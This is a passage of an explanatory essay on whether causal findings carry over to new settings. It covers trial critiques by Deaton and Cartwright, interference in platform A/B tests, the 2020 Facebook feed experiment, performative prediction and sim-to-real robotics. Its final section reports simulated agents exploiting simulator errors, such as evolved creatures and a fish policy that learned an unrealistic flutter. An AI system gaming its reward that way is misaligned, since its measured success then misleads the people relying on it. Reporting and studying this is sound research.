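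Suppose the drug also prevents the symptom in half of those who would otherwise have it, so that G is 0.5. To match the trial, it would then have to cause the symptom in about 26% of everyone else. In the second country, the drug would reduce the risk from 40% to about 35%. The same trial data therefore fit both a case in which the drug does harm and one in which it does good. Huitfeldt and colleagues warn that their approach can be badly biased when a treatment works in both directions, unless the untreated risks are similar. A doctor needs to know how the drug works to rule out effects in both directions. Even the choice between a difference and a ratio therefore requires the kind of knowledge that Deaton and Cartwright say trials can't supply.

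### Defending the trial, and predicting the next one

Guido Imbens, an econometrician at Stanford University, worries about what economists would lose if they took the critics too seriously. In *Comments On: Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, Imbens (2018) sees the spread of trials as part of a broader change that began in the late 1980s, when economists started paying much closer attention to whether their data could isolate a causal effect. He considers this change a major achievement, whatever the limits of experiments. Earlier in the dispute, *Better LATE Than Nothing* (Imbens, 2009) defended the move towards stronger internal validity and clearer statements of which population an estimate describes.

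Deaton and Cartwright answer that researchers often gain this credibility by answering a different question. They need a place where officials allow a lottery and people agree to take part, so they get a reliable estimate for a group that nobody had set out to study. This describes the trade-off fairly, but it doesn't make the less reliable estimate any better. At the grocery chain that Bray and colleagues studied, ordinary records gave a far larger price response than the experiment did, and adjusting that figure for another chain's customers would not correct the error. Imbens's defence is strongest for the first step, getting a reliable estimate, and does little to justify applying that estimate in a new place.

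Abhijit Banerjee, who shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on trials in poor countries, and two colleagues propose that researchers make claims about new places even though any such claim goes beyond the experiment (*Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity*, Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg, 2016). The claims would go in a separate section labelled as speculation, and would be precise enough for a later experiment to prove them wrong. Researchers who have spent years in the field often have a good sense of why a program worked, but a standard research paper has no place for it.

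Their model example is a study by Pascaline Dupas, who found that a short-term subsidy for a better type of bed net had lasting effects on how many people used one. She reasoned that a temporary subsidy should work when people quickly find out how useful a product is. She then made predictions that could be proved wrong: one-time subsidies would increase the later use of cookstoves and water filters, make no difference for water disinfectant, and reduce the later use of deworming drugs.

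The proposal also responds to an old criticism of Duflo and Banerjee's own work. After their trial of extra teachers in two Indian cities, the researchers said that language scores likely rose less in Mumbai because more than 80% of the children there already had the basic language skills that the program taught. Deaton asked how they knew this was "likely", since the trial hadn't tested it. Banerjee and colleagues don't claim that it had, but they say a section for speculation would have made clear that the explanation came from the researchers' own knowledge and intuition. A prediction made before the Mumbai results would have been better evidence than this later explanation.

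The two camps still disagree about whether judgments of external validity are subjective. Banerjee and colleagues say they are, because readers bring different beliefs about how the world works and no experiment in one place can force them to agree about another. Deaton and Cartwright respond that engineers and doctors constantly apply scientific results in new settings, and justify doing so by combining theory, observation and experiment rather than by personal opinion. They also doubt that well-informed people can judge by intuition whether two places are similar enough. The proposal that researchers record their predictions doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because anyone could check how often the predictions were right, and for which kinds of program.

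Other researchers want to change what studies look at. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, work out how to choose a few trial sites whose results will best inform decisions in many other places. Joyce and Cartwright, in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice*, would move effort away from general claims altogether. A school needs to know whether a teaching method will work for its own pupils, so they argue that researchers should study how to make that prediction directly.

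### What happened when people repeated programs or expanded them

Conditional cash transfers, which pay parents to send their children to school or take them to a clinic, are a favourite example of a programme whose results hold in new places. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of the payments' effect on school attendance, which the economist Eva Vivalt collected from a range of countries. All but four are positive, but they range from -8 to +38 percentage points. Each estimate includes some random error, so the true effects probably vary less than this. Even so, a government that relied on the average could badly misjudge how much its payments would change attendance.

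Deaton and Cartwright think the effect usually has the same direction in new places, for reasons anyone can check. Parents must want the money and not object too strongly to schooling, and schools and clinics with enough staff must be within reach. Many countries meet these conditions, but Santiago Levy, who created Mexico's program, has said that some countries that wanted to copy it lacked the clinics that people would have to attend. A collection of separate trials like Vivalt's can show that effects differ, but it is much weaker evidence about why, because the payments, schools and families all differ at once.

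Researchers can reduce that problem by testing much the same program in each place. Banerjee and colleagues did this in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru, with a program that gave very poor families an animal or another productive asset, along with training, coaching and other support. The effects were largely positive, lasting and similar in size, except in Honduras, where the chickens given to families died. Another team found no such benefit in South India, where families in the comparison group got much the same help from other sources. The program may have worked just as well there at helping families, but it added little to what they would have had without it. The six trials show that a program can succeed in very different places, but they are too few to establish which differences matter. For example, the estimates were smaller in the richer countries, but those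 countries also differ from the poorer ones in many other ways.

Who runs a program also seems to matter. Vivalt found that trials of government-run programs typically reported smaller effects than trials of programs run by academics or charities. Governments may take on different programs, or run them in harder places, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the organization. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues ran parallel trials of the same intervention, extra teachers on short-term contracts, under a charity and under the government. According to Deaton and Cartwright, the pattern was similar to Vivalt's. Because the intervention and the country were the same, this is better evidence that delivery matters, though it doesn't show which part of the government's delivery made the difference. "Hire contract teachers" is therefore too vague a description of the trial for a planner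 to rely on, because the organization that does the hiring is part of the treatment.

Expanding a program can also destroy the conditions that made it work. Between 1985 and 1989, Tennessee paid for a trial called Project STAR, which reduced class sizes in randomly selected classrooms for the youngest pupils. According to *Does a successful experiment lead to successful policy?*, the evaluators concluded that smaller classes raised reading and mathematics scores. California later cut class sizes quickly across the state. Hardie and Cartwright say the policy failed there because schools suddenly needed many more teachers and classrooms, so they hired less experienced teachers and took over rooms they had used for other valuable activities. In a small trial, a school can fill a few extra posts without lowering its standards.

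California's experience is a single case without a lottery, and Hardie and Cartwright explain it with hindsight. Californian pupils might have gained less even with excellent teachers. Few cases could settle such questions, because governments have seldom turned a successful trial into a policy in a way that lets researchers compare the two.

Deaton (2019), in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, argues that every trial needs a theory of what will change when the program grows, including prices and the behaviour of people outside the trial. Each participant's effect on outsiders may be too small to measure, but the total may be large enough to cancel the benefit. Researchers can test for some of these effects by treating a small share of people in some areas and a large share in others, as Banerjee and colleagues suggest. If treated people gain less where more of their neighbours are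 treated, the average effect in a small trial will overstate what a national program would achieve. But this design compares areas instead of individuals, so a study large enough to measure the main effect may be too small to detect how that effect changes with scale.

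## Experiments on online platforms

A company that runs a website can test a change on the same site where it plans to use it. In an A/B test, the company shows the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another, then compares what the two groups do. The close similarity between the source and target environments should help the result carry over. However, the test measures the effect of the change with the platform's current users, ranking software and competing sellers, and any of these may differ by the time someone uses the result.

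Suppose the snack shop's owner also sells through an online marketplace and offers a discount there at random. A causal graph of this test has five variables:

- X, whether a shopper gets the discount
- Z, the shopper's interests, which the marketplace infers from past browsing but the owner can't see
- C, competitors' offers
- R, how prominently the marketplace displays the snack to that shopper
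- Y, whether the shopper buys

Arrows run from X, Z and C to both R and Y, and from R to Y. An S-node points at R, because the marketplace may change its ranking software at any time. If the current software moves discounted items up the page and its replacement doesn't, much of the measured gain could disappear.

The marketplace could correct for this because it knows the shoppers' interests. It could use the test to estimate how each kind of shopper responds to the snack in each position, then work out how often the new software would put the snack in that position. The owner can't do this because the shoppers' interests are hidden from the owner. Comparing shoppers who saw the snack in the same position opens a path from the S-node through those interests to their purchases, as adjusting for family income did in the example of the Indian schools.

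### When users affect one another

The usual analysis of an A/B test assumes that treating one user or seller doesn't affect the others, but sellers on a marketplace compete for the same buyers. Suppose 200 similar apartments get 10 bookings each, and the platform raises its fee on a random half of them. If 100 guests switch to the cheaper half, the two groups end up with 9 and 11 bookings per apartment, and the fee seems to reduce bookings by 2 per apartment. If the platform then raises the fee everywhere, those guests have no cheaper apartment to switch to, and bookings may hardly change.

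Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured this error on Airbnb by comparing two ways of randomizing fees. They used people's searches to group similar listings into clusters. They randomized fees listing by listing in a quarter of the clusters and by whole cluster in the rest, where a guest who switched to a similar listing would usually find the same fee policy. In the listing-by-listing test, higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.207 per listing, on a scale that hides Airbnb's real figures. Holtz and colleagues attribute 32.6% of that reduction to interference between listings. The true share is probably higher, because some guests still switch between clusters. In a second experiment, on the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts, they estimated the share at 54% but had too little data to rule out zero.

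Ranking software can also spread a treatment's effects. *Unbiased Platform-Level Causal Estimation for Search Systems* (2025) lists feedback loops as a separate source of interference. For example, software that learns from treated users' clicks may start ranking items differently for everyone else.

A stricter remedy is to split part of the platform into separate small markets. On a video platform, viewers in each group would see videos only from creators in the same group. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect of this separation at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by isolating groups without giving them a treatment. With the same share of viewers, cutting the share of creators from 70% to 10% reduced the time people spent on videos from new, unfamiliar creators by 12.3%. In a group with 2% of viewers and creators, the time fell by 29.8%. The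 effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but companies use these tests mainly to study new creators.

Shen and colleagues explain part of the loss with a simple model. The software shows each viewer the best match it can find, and the best of a few videos tends to be worse than the best of many. If a test keeps a fraction p of the n videos that could suit a viewer, the expected loss in match quality depends on how common exceptionally good matches are:

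- With few exceptional matches (an exponential distribution), the loss is about ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577).
- With more exceptional matches (a power law with exponent α), the loss is about 1 − p^(1/α).

Keeping only a tenth of the videos causes a loss of about 31% under the first formula when n is 1,000, and 16% when n is a million. Under the second formula, with α = 10, the loss is about 21% at either size, so a bigger platform doesn't reduce it. Both groups in an isolated test have the same loss, so the comparison between them is fair. But the test measures the change's effect on a platform with fewer good videos than the one where the company will launch it. In a selection diagram, an S-node at the supply of videos represents this difference.

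### Ads that reach different people

When advertisers test two ads on a platform, different kinds of people see each ad, although advertisers often assume the groups are random. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that the platform randomly chooses which users are eligible for each ad, but its software then shows each ad to the eligible users it predicts are most likely to respond. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

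Braun and Schwartz give the example of a landscaper who compares an ad about beautiful gardens with one about saving water. Some invented numbers show how the test can pick the wrong ad:

| | Nature lovers who respond | Decorators who respond | Nature lovers among those who see the ad | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty ad | 10% | 4% | 20% | 5.2% |
| Water-saving ad | 8% | 2% | 80% | 6.8% |

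The beauty ad does better with both groups, but the water-saving ad wins the test because the platform shows it mostly to nature lovers, who respond more to any ad from this business. The landscaper sees only the overall results in the last column.

In 2018, Braun and Schwartz tested job ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram, reaching 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers. Braun and Schwartz can't tell how much the audiences differed in the traits that most affect whom the software shows each ad, because the platform doesn't report those traits.

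In a much larger study, *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across 181,890 A/B tests on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook and employs four of the five authors. 25% of the comparisons between audiences showed a statistically significant difference, whereas about 5% would have if random groups had seen the ads. Burtch and colleagues found no such imbalance in 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, because in those tests the software selects people the same way for both groups. But as Braun and Schwartz point out, these tests measure each ad's effect on its own audience, so comparing the effects of two ads still means comparing two audiences.

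Burtch and colleagues regard divergent delivery as an intended feature, since advertisers want to know which campaign will do better with the platform's usual targeting. This is a good defence when the advertiser will run the winning ad on the same platform. But Detroit also wanted to use the lessons for posters and job fairs, where no software chooses who sees the message, and the test may be a bad guide for those.

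Researchers who want to compare only the ads can reduce the problem. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when both campaigns used the same strict settings, even in the 72 numbers that Meta uses to describe each user for targeting. But only three tests in their sample qualified, and they added 17 older tests and one of their own. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of how comments under posts affect readers, built on this advice by setting its campaign to maximize reach instead of engagement.

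### The Facebook feed dispute

Platforms can also change while researchers are studying them. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 American election. For three months from September 24, they showed a random group of consenting users the newest posts first, while others kept Facebook's usual ranking. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platform and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

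During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that these changes altered the experiment's comparison group. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March.

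If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed (0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). The effect would be roughly half as large but in the same direction. This estimate is rough because the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment, the two datasets define "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

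The random assignment was still sound, so the experiment measured the difference between the two feeds during those three months. But the result may not apply to Facebook's ranking at other times, because Meta had changed the mechanism at the S-node.

The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but Bagchi and colleagues object that it didn't report the emergency changes, known as break-glass measures. The dispute has since widened to whether the researchers were independent of Meta. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who took part in the project, reject a claim that the academics let Meta control how they coded their variables. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. Even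 if the researchers were fully independent, that wouldn't show which version of the ranking their results describe.

A later paper from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), makes the finding on attitudes more believable. It reports an experiment that cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources in their feeds by about 70% without measurably changing their attitudes. The emergency changes probably affected exposure less than that, so they are unlikely to explain why attitudes stayed the same.

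But switching off a ranking algorithm may not reverse the effects it has already had. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on the social network X in 2023, which moved some users from a chronological feed to the ranked one and others from the ranked feed to the chronological one. Switching the ranking on moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Users had begun following conservative activists whom the ranking showed them, and they kept following them after it was switched off. So an experiment that only switches a ranking off can't show how it affected people when they first used it.

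### How results age

The political scientist Kevin Munger considers such changes a general problem for research on online behaviour. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) uses the term "temporal validity" for external validity when the target is in the future. The future can contain new kinds of case, which reweighting old results can't cover, just as it couldn't cover the tourists missing from the simulated snack shop. For example, censorship used to give governments favourable media coverage, but studies from that time couldn't show what would happen once many people carried a phone with a camera.

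The Facebook experiment soon became out of date. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger points out that after the experiment ended, Instagram, which the same project studied, moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in response to TikTok. Nobody can repeat the study on the platform as it was in 2020.

Results last longer where the world changes slowly. Munger cites work by Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, who used 166 sets of census data from different countries and years to study how the sexes of a family's first two children affect whether the parents have more. With more than 50 sets, they could generally predict the effect in other countries and years without systematic error. These predictions would still fail in a country that strictly enforced a two-child limit, where the effect would be zero.

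In *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) reply that Munger's pessimism applies to researchers who refuse to assume anything beyond their data, and that other knowledge can supply what the data lack. They are right that a new variable doesn't make every old result useless. The snack shop's owner, for example, could ignore the tourists as long as they were rare. But someone has to justify leaving out the S-node, and outsiders may not know enough to do so on a platform that often changes its software.

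### When using a result changes the mechanism

Unlike in the cases so far, the environment can also change because someone acts on the result. Suppose the owner of a real snack shop tests a 10% discount on random single days. Sales run at a rate of 130 a week on discount days and 100 on other days, so the owner expects a permanent discount to raise weekly profit from $100 to $104. The shop across the street ignores one-day discounts but matches the discount when it becomes permanent. Sales then settle at 105 a week, and weekly profit falls to $84.

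If the rival matches the discount in a fraction m of weeks, average weekly profit is $0.80 × (130 − 25m), so the discount raises profit only if m is below 20%. The owner can't estimate m from more single-day tests, because the rival reacts only to a lasting discount. The owner has to run a longer test or learn how the rival sets prices. In the selection diagram, an arrow runs from the discount to the rival's price, and an S-node points at the rival's price because the reaction exists only in the target.

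The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists were using estimates of how households and firms behaved under past policies to predict the effects of new ones. Lucas objected that people make decisions with the current policy in mind, so a new policy changes the behaviour that economists had treated as fixed.

A prediction can also change behaviour. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can turn out wrong because drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a jam. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention, and mentions that house price estimates by the property website Zillow affect sale prices.

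Machine learning usually assumes that a model doesn't affect the data. Performative risk drops this assumption:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model, ℓ is its error on a case z, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once people use the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the result as a cycle in which developers fit a model, its use shifts the data, and they refit the model.

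Whether this cycle settles down depends on how strongly people react. Suppose an app forecasts each journey time by copying the last one, and drivers respond to a forecast of f minutes so that the journey takes 50 − 0.5f minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes leads to a journey of 40, a forecast of 40 leads to 30, and a forecast of 30 leads to 35. The forecasts approach 33.3 minutes, where the forecast matches the journey. If drivers react more strongly and the journey takes 80 − 1.5f minutes, a forecast of 32 would be correct, but copying the last journey moves the forecasts away from it. Starting at 30, they go to 35, then 27.5, then 38.75.

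*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible, however they affect the outcome, but shows that they are often undesirable. Say a marketplace predicts that a new snack will sell 5 packets, so puts it on the tenth page and sells 5. If it had predicted 50 and put the snack on the first page, it might have sold 50. Both predictions would then be accurate, so a company that judges its model only by accuracy has no reason to prefer the second.

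### Training on simulated shoppers

Testing new ranking software on real customers can be expensive, so a platform may want to train it on simulated ones first. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt, a simulator built from about 400 million records from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. One neural network generated shoppers and their searches. Others learned to imitate how shoppers and the search engine respond to each other, while a further network learned to distinguish the imitations from real sessions.

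The records came from a part of the real site where the search engine chose its responses at random, which avoided the kind of confounding that caused errors in Iyer's world model.

The researchers trained a search policy in the simulator and tested it on real shoppers. Shoppers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages it produced, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies that learned directly from the same records. Revenue was more than 2% higher. This is good evidence that some of what the policy learned carried over to real shoppers, although the researchers don't report a comparison with Taobao's regular search engine.

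The simulator was less reliable for actions unlike those in the records. A powerful training method could find a policy that did well with simulated shoppers and poorly with real ones. Shi, Yu and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for actions larger than most of those in the records:

r′ = r / (1 + ρ max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

Here r is the original reward, ‖a‖ is the size of the action, μ is the size at which the penalty begins, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Policies trained with this penalty always did better on the real site than policies trained without it. The penalty limits how far a policy can depart from past practice, so it may rule out some real improvements.

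The researchers also tested the policy in new simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over random choices shrank over time. A policy trained in a simpler simulator, which copied shoppers' recorded behaviour directly, did worse than random choices after a month.

*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes *Virtual-Taobao* because it doesn't represent specific products and because the search engine's actions don't affect what a simulated shopper does in the next round. An agent can't learn the delayed effects of its choices from such shoppers. More recent simulators such as *AutoVend* and *RetailBench* track stock and prices over time, but the trial on Taobao is stronger evidence that a policy can carry over to the real world, because it involved real shoppers.

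## Robots and game-playing agents trained in simulation

Engineers often train robots in simulation because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break. They can then run the same policy on a real robot, so robotics has many direct tests of whether knowledge learned in simulation holds in the real world.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two gaps. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments. For example, simulators usually treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, simplify friction and ignore the drop in a battery's voltage under load. The performance gap, which most roboticists call the sim-to-real gap, is the difference in how well one policy performs in the two environments. A policy can perform well in the real environment despite a large reality gap if it isn't sensitive to the simulator's errors,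 but even one small error can ruin a policy that relies on it.

### Measuring, varying and adapting

Engineers can measure the real system and set the simulator's parameters to match, which they call system identification. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, did this for a soft robotic fish whose single motor bends a flexible tail:

- They swung the tail in air at four frequencies and worked out its stiffness from the force this took. It was almost four times as stiff as their idealized model.
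- They replayed recorded motor movements in the simulator and adjusted 15 numbers that describe the water's forces until the simulated fish followed the real one's path.
- They checked the result on swims that they hadn't used for the fitting.

The researchers measured the stiffness first because, if the simulated tail had been too soft, they would have had to overestimate the water's drag in the second step to compensate. In early attempts, before they fixed the fish's mass distribution, some combinations of parameters made the simulated fish swim backwards. A fitted parameter can therefore compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) adds that values fitted for one simulator may not work in another, because simulators implement physics differently.

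Another method, domain randomization, varies the uncertain parameters from one training episode to the next, so that the policy has to work across the whole range of values. Maloney and colleagues varied the mass of the fish's head and body by up to 5%, the tail's stiffness by 15% and the water's forces by 20%.

The agent can also adapt after deployment, using data from the real environment. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) describes an agent that estimates from experience what kind of environment it is in, and takes fewer risks while the estimate is poor. Suppose two environments require opposite actions in the same situation, and the wrong action results in a loss of at least δ in either. Han and Feng prove that a policy that can't tell them apart has an expected loss of at least δ/2 in one of them,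 however much data it trained on. Yamin and colleagues' result about memory holds for the same reason.

Engineers can use real data to correct the simulator and then retrain the policy. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) does this for traffic lights. One model learns from data from the target environment what each action leads to there, and another finds the action that would produce the same result in the simulator. However, the test used a second simulation with bad weather in place of real roads.

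### What randomization assumes

Suppose a robot has to push a puck so that it stops at a mark one metre away. A puck that starts at speed v slides a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s². If μ is 0.3, the right speed is 2.42 metres per second. A policy that trained only on this floor will always use that speed. The puck will stop after 75 centimetres if the real μ is 0.4, and after 1.5 metres if it is 0.2.

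If the designers vary μ between 0.2 and 0.4 during training, a policy without memory must still use one speed for every floor, so it will miss on most of them. On a floor where μ = 0.4, a policy with memory can push one puck at 2.42 metres per second, detect that it stops after 75 centimetres, and push the next at 2.80, the right speed for that floor.

In the selection diagram, arrows run from the push and from friction to the distance, and an S-node points at friction. The transport formula has the same form as the one for age:

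P*(distance | do(push)) = Σ_μ P(distance | do(push), μ) P*(μ)

The simulator supplies the first term for each value of μ in its range, and the first real push provides evidence about the second term. This works only if two assumptions hold.

The policy's training carries over more reliably if the real friction coefficient, μ, lies within the range used in simulation. If the real μ is 0.6, outside that range, the first puck stops after 50 centimetres, which never happened in training. The policy may respond as it would to the roughest floor in training and push the next puck at 2.80 metres per second again, in which case the puck stops after 67 centimetres.

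**The designers varied every mechanism that differs.** Suppose μ is 0.3, but the real motor delivers only 90% of the speed that the policy requests. The first puck stops after 81 centimetres, so the agent estimates μ at 0.37. It requests 2.69 metres per second for the next push, and the puck stops on the mark because the two errors cancel out. The agent's pushing skill carries over even though its friction estimate is wrong. But if the agent relies on that estimate and leaves the puck on an 18-degree ramp, the puck will slide off, because it would stay on slopes of up to 20 degrees if μ were 0.37 but stays only up to 17 degrees when μ is 0.3.

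Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, build both assumptions into their theory by requiring that one of the simulated environments match the real one exactly. Under some further conditions, they prove that the policy's regret over H steps grows at most roughly in proportion to √H, so the average regret per step shrinks over a long run. One condition is that the agent can always get from any state to any other in a reasonable time, which isn't true of a robot that can break itself.

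These assumptions are sufficient for transfer, but not always necessary. The fish trained with a nearly ideal simulated motor, and Maloney and colleagues found after deployment that the real motor was far weaker and slower to respond. They hadn't varied the motor's strength or response speed in training. The policy still brought the fish within 5 centimetres of its target in 11 of 22 undisturbed swims, and in 5 of 8 where they disturbed the fish or the water. The policy kept receiving the target's position from an overhead camera, so it could correct the fish's course even when a stroke didn't move the fish as expected.

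### Keeping the causal graph and re-estimating the probabilities

Simulators may be more reliable about which variables affect each other than about how strongly. In Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a wheeled robot has to cross a poster session and a buffet without getting stuck in the crowd. An algorithm learned a causal graph from an hour of simulated data for each event. In the graph, time and place determine how crowded a spot is, crowds and obstacles slow the robot, and its speed affects how much battery it uses.

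For the real robot, Castri and colleagues kept the graph and re-estimated all its probabilities from two minutes of observations per event. Twenty volunteers acted as the crowd. The robot used these probabilities to plan detours around the crowds. It reached all 10 waypoints at the poster session and all 9 at the buffet, while a standard shortest-path planner reached 3 of 9 and 2 of 6, respectively, before stopping.

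These figures come from very few real journeys, and the standard planner had no forecast of where crowds would form. The comparison shows that such forecasts help, but not that the robot needed a causal graph to make them. Castri and colleagues also didn't run the real robot with the simulator's original probabilities, so it is unclear how much the two minutes of data improved its performance.

In a selection diagram for this method, every mechanism may have an S-node, and the simulator contributes only the arrows. The arrows can still be useful, because they show which calculation to do. Obstacles both slow the robot and drain its battery, so they confound the effect of speed S on battery use L. The robot can correct for this by averaging over the obstacles, o:

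P(L | do(S)) = Σ_o P(L | S, o) P(o)

In simulation, this formula predicted battery use better than an ordinary conditional probability at every obstacle rate Castri and colleagues tried. The real journeys used too little battery to test it. The method would also fail if the simulator left out a causal link that exists in the real world. For example, if real people gathered around the robot out of curiosity, its route would affect the crowd, and re-estimating the probabilities in this graph could not capture that effect.

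### Simulated and real scores

Developers also use simulators to choose which policy to put on a real robot, so they need to know whether a policy's simulated score predicts its real one. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), by the AI company World Labs, reports that it does. It describes policies trained entirely in simulations of real workspaces. Real robots then ran several of them for an hour without help, on tasks such as plugging in cables and moving test tubes. For a task in which a robot passes a cube from one hand to the other, the company ran each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times in reality. It says that the simulation ranked the versions correctly and showed regions of success and failure similar to those in the real trials. This is the company's own account of a proprietary product, and it charts the scores without stating their correlation.

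*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) reports a more detailed test with a cheap robot arm that follows instructions such as "place the spool between the whistle and the tape". Hickok ran five policies in simulation and on the real arm, using the same 45 object arrangements in both. None of the policies had trained on data from the real arm in this setup.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
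|---|---|---|
| Language model, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The ranking was the same in simulation and in reality, but success rates in simulation were 9 to 31 percentage points too high. Hickok traces much of the failure on one task to a plastic bin that was lighter in reality, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. An S-node at the bin's mass would represent this difference, and weighing the bin would have revealed it.

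Other simulators give success rates that are too low. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy for stacking dishes succeeded in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found one cause in five widely used benchmarks. After a policy had put an object in the right place, the simulator sometimes calculated a false contact that threw the object back out. Since simulated scores can be too high or too low, developers can't correct them by subtracting a standard amount.

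Simulations rank policies more reliably than they predict success rates. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that a simulation picked the better of two policies in 8 of 9 comparisons, although its success rates were wrong by 31 points on average. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated scores for picking up objects and results from 752 real tasks in a separate project.

However, many of these tests compare only a few policies. A random ranking would put three policies in the right order one time in six, and five policies one time in 120. Sometimes the real results are too noisy to rank the policies. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026), real trials could rank two policies with confidence on only two of five tasks, and the simulations matched the real ranking on one of those.

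Researchers usually check a simulator against the setup they built it to imitate. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports a harder test, comparing three existing simulators with 1,115 new trials on a real robot. The rank correlation between the policies' simulated and real results, which is 1 when the two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators. A simulator that ranks policies well for one robot and workspace may therefore not do so for another. Giving the policies a little extra training in the best simulator raised its correlation to 0.88.

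A policy can have similar success rates in simulation and the real world but do the task differently in each. *X2Real* (2026) reports this for a policy that put a spoon in a bowl in all the real trials and 80% of the simulated ones. The paper found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates for general tasks, but this fell to 0.74 when it included three tasks that required precision.

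A ranking is enough for choosing between policies, but not for deciding whether the best one is safe to use. *MANIGUARD* (2026) found that simulation ranked three policies correctly by safety in all four matched settings but didn't show how often each would act unsafely. Running more simulations may not help. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a method that combines many simulated trials with a few real ones to estimate real performance. When simulated and real outcomes were only weakly correlated, adding simulated trials made the estimate no more precise than using the real trials alone.

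### Policies that exploit simulator errors

A simulator can be accurate for almost every action and still produce a bad policy. If it greatly overestimates the value of one action in a thousand, training will tend to produce a policy that uses that action.

Researchers have known for decades that simulated agents can exploit errors in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples from evolved creatures. When Karl Sims tried to evolve swimming creatures, some exploited errors in the simulated physics, and they evolved more realistic movements only after he fixed the errors. In another case, the simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies to save computing time. Creatures evolved bodies of only a few cells and exploited the less accurate physics that the longer steps produced.

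The robotic fish could have exploited its simulator in a similar way. The simulator calculated the tail's thrust from its speed at each moment and ignored the swirls of water left by earlier strokes:

thrust ∝ (A · 2πf)²

Here A is the size of the stroke and f is the number of tail strokes per second. A 30-degree stroke once a second gives the same simulated thrust as a 3-degree flutter ten times a second. When a policy could command the motor without restriction, it learned to flutter, although Maloney and colleagues had measured the water's forces only for slower strokes. They expected the flutter to fail in real water but never tested it on the fish.

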